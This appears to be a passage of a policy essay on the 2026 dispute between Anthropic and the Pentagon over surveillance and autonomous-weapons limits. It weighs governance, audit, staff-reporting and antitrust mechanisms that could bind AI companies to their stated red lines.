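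An unnamed official was less positive, telling Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. But the official mostly blamed the restrictions on those systems, such as having no AI in the inbox, so lifting them might help more than bringing back Claude.

Anthropic's refusal visibly forced the Pentagon to rebuild software and find new suppliers during a war, but none of this shows that the company prevented either of the uses it objected to. The Pentagon denied wanting them, and nobody outside the government can check whether it has since used another company's model for mass surveillance or autonomous attacks.

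### Making the next refusal matter less

Michael concluded that the Pentagon was wrong to rely on one model, regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic. "So the number one idea is to get multiple models," he said in September. Using several models makes sense even for a military that never argues with its suppliers, because the best model changes often. It also moves the Pentagon down the table above, from one supplier towards eight. A company that refused in 2027 would probably cause far less disruption than Anthropic did and have less bargaining power.

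Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, take this idea further by proposing that each commercial model be a replaceable part of software the government owns. That software would decide which model gets a task, check the answer against the government's rules, send it to a human for approval and keep a record. Before buying a model, the military would ask whether a mission could continue if the supplier changed its policy or withdrew.

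Nobody has tested Wei and Shu's design, and seven months of work on Maven suggests that swapping models is harder than it looks. Anthropic might like that the design does not let a model's output trigger an attack directly. A military that followed it would give itself a rule close to Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, but could later remove that rule without asking anyone.

A government could also avoid the suppliers' terms by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government with its own copy does not depend on a company's policies or survival. The government could also retrain its copy to refuse less. If such a model were good enough for the job, the government would be certain to find a substitute, however many companies refused.

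Grogan wrote in March that open models had already caught up with the best commercial ones. This was too optimistic, since the best open models were still some months behind in December. Most of the leading ones are also Chinese, as he acknowledges, and a Pentagon that feared hidden behavior in Claude would hardly feel safer with those. There are American open models, including some from Meta and OpenAI, and a model several months behind may be adequate for routine jobs. But the replacements officials have named so far are ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, so the Pentagon does not seem to have needed open models.

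### Mythos and the agencies that came back

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were asking for Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. It is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which helps defenders repair them but could also help attackers. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive work. There were about 40, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. Anthropic had briefed senior officials from several agencies before the release and later helped government partners use the model, at no cost to national-security customers.

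Among these agencies, the Treasury had announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and part of the Energy Department had sent stop-work orders. By April both departments wanted to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in the financial system and the electric grid, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned it*, which relays an Axios report. An official told Axios that every agency except the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic. The agencies could legally do so because Judge Lin's temporary order of 26 March had blocked Trump's ban.

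Even the Pentagon was divided, as its own NSA was reportedly using Mythos in April. Michael told CNBC in May that the model was "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker, and that the whole government was dealing with it together. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work so closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk. A defender of the designation could argue that a tool for finding software flaws is less dangerous than a model that helps choose targets. That argument is fair for the electric grid but weaker for the NSA, whose own systems are among the most sensitive in the government.

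Anthropic still depended on government decisions in other ways. In June, agencies' technology leaders complained that the White House had not told them how to get or use Mythos, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). That month's export restrictions covered a later version, Mythos 5, and the administration took two weeks to approve access for more than 100 American organisations, according to *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (The News International, 2026). *CEO de Anthropic y Trump mantuvieron su primer encuentro* (Infobae, 2026) reported that by September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had imposed the controls, said Anthropic was on the right side.

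Agencies most likely came back because they could not get anything comparable elsewhere in April. On the substitution model, Anthropic was nearly the only supplier, which gave it influence whether or not it had refused the Pentagon. That influence would shrink once a competitor caught up. A safety-focused company with an ordinary AI model might have stayed shut out of the whole government, so Anthropic's experience is a poor guide to how refusal would affect a weaker company.

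### Regulation after refusing and after agreeing

In early September Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. On 14 September Trump replied on Truth Social that the government had stopped people like Amodei from doing bad things, and mocked him for posing as an angel. Critics then circulated a document in the White House accusing Amodei of attacking Trump and having deep ties to the Democratic Party, according to Infobae.

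On 27 September, two days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court, Trump had dinner with its CEO, Dario Amodei. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* noted that Trump had rejected the safeguards Amodei was asking for. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. Anthropic still had access to the White House after refusing the Pentagon, and OpenAI, which had agreed, had not visibly gained better access.

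The place may not be worth much. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". When administration officials met the companies again on 3 December, each company agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for an independent board committee to review its compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments could matter more if the government makes them law, which it was considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But they are about how companies control their models, and none of those the White House listed would limit what the military does with the models.

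OpenAI has asked for a good deal of regulation since it signed with the Pentagon. In July it supported federal testing of advanced models, possibly by the Commerce Department. In October it told California's governor that it supported mandatory shutdown controls and yearly independent audits, Broadband Breakfast reported. Trump signed an executive order in June that set up voluntary testing under the NSA. OpenAI's lead for national-security strategy, Caroline Zier, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense.

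Nothing public shows that the Pentagon agreement made officials more receptive to these proposals. The agreement may have made OpenAI's position more consistent, because a company that wants elected officials to set the limits ought to lobby them for good limits. A sceptical legislator might still ask why OpenAI wants rules in law that it did not insist on in its contract. In California, the attorney general's November lawsuit over OpenAI's testing practices probably hurts the company's credibility more than anything it signed with the Pentagon.

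Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. According to the newsletter Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI decided few races, but campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and industry-backed groups did poorly. This should help Anthropic, whose supporters in court include Avril Haines, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, all former senior officials under Democratic presidents. Anthropic also partly funds a political group, so some of its influence comes from money and would exist even if it had never refused anything.

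The same support could hurt Anthropic with Republicans by making the company's limits easier to describe as a partisan cause. Amodei had backed Kamala Harris in 2024, well before the dispute.

### Influence from inside and from refusing

People who favour accepting the government's terms expect a company to gain influence by working with officials every day. If they are right, companies that accept should get better terms over time, official policy should start to reflect their advice, and a company that refuses should lose its access. OpenAI won a clause on purchased data after signing, but it could not prevent Anthropic's designation. OpenAI's advice may have affected the Pentagon's revised rules on autonomous weapons, but outsiders cannot tell until the Pentagon publishes them. Anthropic lost its defence work, as predicted, but kept its access to the White House.

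People who favour refusing expect a company to gain influence because others know it will walk away. They predict that legislators will then take up its limits and that other companies will find it easier to keep their own. The best evidence for this is that Democrats began writing bills on both disputed uses within weeks of the break, although none has become law. Other companies, including Google, have mostly relaxed their limits.

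Each approach seems to have depended on the other. Without Anthropic's public refusal in February, OpenAI would have had less reason to ask for its clause on purchased data, and the Pentagon less reason to grant it. The refusal, in turn, attracted so much attention because Anthropic had already sold Claude to the Pentagon and the military relied on it.

Two documents due in the coming months could help show which forecasts are right. If the Pentagon's revised directive adopts OpenAI's test that human judgment must be "meaningful in practice", that would suggest the Pentagon is listening to insiders. The other document, the next defence bill, could restrict the use of AI on purchased data about Americans, a practice Anthropic made into a public issue.

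## What could bind a company to its limits

Whether a company refuses a government or works with it, the approach depends on the company keeping its limits after public attention moves on. The executives who set a limit can often remove it just as easily. The company's legal form, published policies, staff or outside reviewers might stop them, but there is no public case of any of these preventing a company from dropping a red line for a military customer.

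### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary corporation generally have to serve its shareholders' financial interests, but these companies' directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares, gives its public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

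Public benefit corporation status mostly protects directors who turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, argued in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story, that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors had to sell, even if they thought he would run it badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. For the same reason, shareholders would find it hard to sue Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

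The form does much less to make directors refuse. Only shareholders can sue over the balance the directors strike, and in a listed company they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's share price in early December, $2 million bought about 17,000 shares, so many pension funds could sue, but an American whose records Claude had analysed could sue only if she owned that many shares.

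A shareholder who did sue would probably lose. Delaware law protects a decision by informed directors with no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. The directors could argue that helping a democracy defend itself benefits humanity, which is Anthropic's own reason for selling to the military. Courts have had little chance to develop a stricter test, because few public benefit corporations are publicly traded. La Nación named the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade as two that are.

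### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic added a second protection in 2023. It created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave the trust special shares that let it elect a growing number of directors over time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust can now elect and remove a majority of the board, or four of the seven directors according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

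The trust elects three of the board's seven directors by itself and nominates a fourth, who could break a tie. But the board's nominating committee must agree before that fourth director can join or leave, and the founders will probably control the committee, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that Anthropic was putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of those votes. In a serious dispute with the founders, the trust could count on only three of the seven board votes.

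A lawyer who compared the drafts of the prospectus found that the first one left control with the trust and a later one added the founders' 50.1%, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The founders hold that 50.1% through a single share and decide among themselves, usually by majority, how to vote it. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days, the company takes the share back after a further 450 days, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that reviewed the final prospectus. The trust would keep its seats and might then become much more powerful.

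For now, the trust cannot itself dismiss Dario Amodei or cancel a contract. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it can act only by choosing directors, who could do either. The seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and have a majority of shareholder votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over safety, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz read the prospectus similarly, calling the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

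The trust also can't oppose a decision it doesn't know about. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examines the charter in force before the listing, which required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Supplying Claude to a new agency might count, but deleting a sentence from an existing contract probably would not. The agreement that governs the trust was still unpublished in October, and one of the trust's board seats had been empty since May.

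The trust has used its power to choose directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. There is no public case of it removing a director or reversing a decision. Anthropic's refusal in February is not evidence that the trust works, since the company's managers wanted to refuse anyway.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, leaving a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new public benefit corporation. The Foundation chooses all of the corporation's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can order safety measures, including stopping the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the corporation's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions.

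On paper, this structure is stronger than Anthropic's trust because the Foundation controls every seat on the corporation's board, and two public officials have an agreement they can try to enforce. But when the new structure began, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chaired the safety committee. If the corporation's board approved a concession to the Pentagon, the Foundation's review would be done mostly by people who had already approved it.

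The committee's best-known power, stopping a release, is also better suited to a dangerous new model than to a military customer who wants looser terms for a model that OpenAI released months ago. Before it could intervene in a case like that, the committee would have to treat surveillance or targeting as a safety question, and its members could reasonably disagree about that. The committee was already in place when OpenAI signed its February agreement with the Pentagon and when it adopted a looser position on autonomous weapons in July. There is no public sign that the committee objected to either decision.

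### Promises the company can rewrite

A usage policy restricts customers but does not stop the supplier from changing the rules or granting exceptions. Anthropic's policy expressly allows exceptions for governments. Other customers would have no obvious grounds to complain if the Pentagon got looser terms.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude might be harder to get around. Abiri quotes its instruction that Claude refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If Anthropic trained a military model this way, managers who wanted to drop the limit would have to retrain the model as well as edit a contract, so more employees would know about the change. But Anthropic has said it would not necessarily train military models on this constitution, and the constitution does not govern what the company agrees to in a contract.

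Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic dangers from more capable models. Under earlier versions, the company promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. On 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic published a rewrite that dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that pausing would achieve little if competitors carried on. The policy is unrelated to the two limits in the Pentagon talks, so the timing is poor evidence that Hegseth caused the change. The change does show that Anthropic could withdraw even its best-known safety commitment without an outsider's consent. The company made the change openly and explained its reasons, which allowed critics to respond.

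In its July principles, OpenAI promised to treat decisions about individual government projects as precedents for later ones, building up a body of "case law". It will share these precedents within the company, as far as legal and security obligations allow, but has not promised to publish them. It also promised to communicate changes to the principles "directly", but did not say to whom.

Precedents bind courts partly because lawyers can read earlier decisions and appeal when a judge ignores them. OpenAI would write its own decisions, interpret them and control who sees them. The decisions could still be useful internally. An employee reviewing a request for surveillance could point to a similar one that OpenAI had refused, and managers would have to explain the difference. But with a classified project, few employees might be allowed to read the earlier decision.

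### Staff who object

Employees are likely to learn of a concession before outsiders do, because some of them have to negotiate the contract or prepare the model. Reporting it safely is harder. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for staff who work on catastrophic risks, and bans retaliation against them. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The law would probably not protect an employee who reported that the company now allowed a lawful form of surveillance.

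Staff with security clearances can take classified concerns to the Pentagon's inspector general or to Congress. Federal law protects employees of many contractors who report gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a violation of law connected with a contract. A company can break its own public promise without doing any of these things.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may make employees more cautious. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

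The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

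Neither account connects the dismissals with a military contract, so the dismissals are not evidence that OpenAI punishes opposition to its Pentagon work. It is hard to judge who is right without the investigation's findings and the messages to METR, and it would help to know whether OpenAI had tolerated similar but less embarrassing disclosures. But even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly, other employees now know that contact with an approved outsider can get them fired. Someone worried about a classified contract would risk much more, because revealing classified information can be a crime.

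### Publishing the terms and checking them

A company could make its limits harder to change in secret by publishing the contract clauses that contain them. A sentence forbidding domestic surveillance reveals nothing about a military operation, and OpenAI has already published several such clauses. A later amendment could cancel a published clause, so the company would also have to state regularly that no other document has changed it.

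Without the company's cooperation, outsiders have to wait months to learn about its contracts. Biddle published his findings on the July 2025 contracts 14 months after the companies signed them, and OpenAI's February 2026 agreement became public after about six months.

Anthropic's listing adds another possible check. If the company secretly allowed one of the two uses and its executives told investors that it still refused both, shareholders could sue for fraud. They would have to persuade a court that the statement mattered to investors. That would be harder because sales to government agencies are a tiny share of Anthropic's revenue, but the two limits are a large part of its public reputation. Executives could avoid such a lawsuit by saying nothing, since federal rules keep classified information out of company filings.

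Independent auditors with security clearances could deal with much of this secrecy. They would read the full contract and every amendment, compare them with the company's public promises, and publish a short finding on whether they matched. This should take days or weeks. Checking how the military used the model would take far longer and require access to military records. The company and the Pentagon would both have to give the auditors access, and neither appears to have arranged such an audit. The audits that six companies promised under the White House accord cover the companies' control of their own models, not military contracts.

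OpenAI's $5 million program for government oversight bodies could help them discover that an agency had misused a model, but the public would not learn from it whether OpenAI had relaxed its terms. According to OpenAI, the oversight bodies would keep whatever they found with its tools, and only authorized officials could see it.

Inspectors general and congressional committees can already ask for classified contracts, but they mainly check whether the government has followed the law, so a lawful concession might not interest them. Their independence is also a concern. In January 2025 Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, leaving it without enough members to act formally.

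### Common terms and antitrust law

AI companies could also make it easier to refuse by agreeing with one another to keep the same limits. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and good intentions are not always a defence.

In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. The lawyers were selling to the government and had a political message, but the Court still treated their refusal as an illegal boycott.

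AI companies would have a better case than the lawyers, because they would not be asking for more money and would still compete on price and quality. But a joint refusal to sell for particular uses would be legally risky. The Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law, is part of the government whose demands the companies would be refusing.

There are safer ways to cooperate. Each company can set its own limits independently and publish them, and companies can lobby Congress together for a law. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge an agreement. The Defense Production Act allows some voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, but the government has to approve the agreement. OpenAI tried a simpler approach when it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, but the request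 failed.

### A secret concession

Suppose that in 2027 an AI company's executives sign a classified contract amendment letting an intelligence agency use its model to analyse purchased data about millions of Americans. They leave the company's published red line against mass surveillance unchanged. The agency's lawyers have approved the work, and both sides are happy with the deal.

Anthropic's public page on exceptions did not mention its looser terms for the Pentagon on cyber operations. Those terms became public because the two sides ended up in court. A concession that satisfied everyone involved would not lead to a lawsuit, so it would not come out this way.

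The company might not even tell most of its own directors about the amendment. If a company does classified work, federal rules generally require its chief executive and board chair to have security clearances, but allow the board to exclude other directors from classified information. At Anthropic, Dario and Daniela Amodei hold those two positions. The directors chosen by the trust could therefore not know about the amendment unless they had insisted on clearances and access.

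The times below are rough estimates:

| Mechanism | Would it detect the concession? | Could it reverse it? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder suit over public benefit | No | Unlikely | Years after discovery |
| Anthropic's trust | Only if someone tells it | Yes, with enough directors on its side | Weeks or months after discovery |
| OpenAI Foundation | Only if its directors know or someone tells them | Yes, by instructing or replacing the corporation's directors | Weeks after discovery |
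| Published policies and internal precedents | No | No | Never by themselves |
| Staff | Yes, if someone who knows reports it | Only by persuading managers or directors | Days to years |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Possibly, if the government releases the clause | No | Six months or more |
| Audit by cleared reviewers | Yes, if they see every amendment | No | At the next audit |
| Terms shared with competitors | No | No | Never by themselves |
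| Inspector general or Congress | Yes, if they ask for the contract | Congress could change the law | Months to years |

Nearly everything that could reverse the decision depends on someone else discovering it, and at present that person is most likely to be an employee. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 employees know about the amendment and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it outside the company within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is about 33%. This falls to about 10% if only 10 employees know, or to about 18% if 40 know but fear of dismissal halves each one's chance of reporting it. A company can therefore make discovery much less likely by limiting who knows.

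An annual audit would depend less on one person's courage. If the auditors reported to Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation as well as to the public, the people with power over the board would learn of a concession within a year, though they might still accept it. Managers could hide an amendment from the auditors, but they would then have to lie to the auditors as well as the public.

A company could go further by writing its red lines into its charter. Delaware charters are public records, so executives could not change one secretly. A shareholder could also ask a court to block a contract that violated the charter, though the court might hesitate if the contract was with the Pentagon. Anthropic's charter names only a broad public purpose, and its founders would give up some of their own freedom by adding specific limits. They might also worry about the government's response, because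 after the D.C. Circuit's decision in September, the Pentagon might consider a supplier that cannot legally drop a restriction a greater supply chain risk than one that can.
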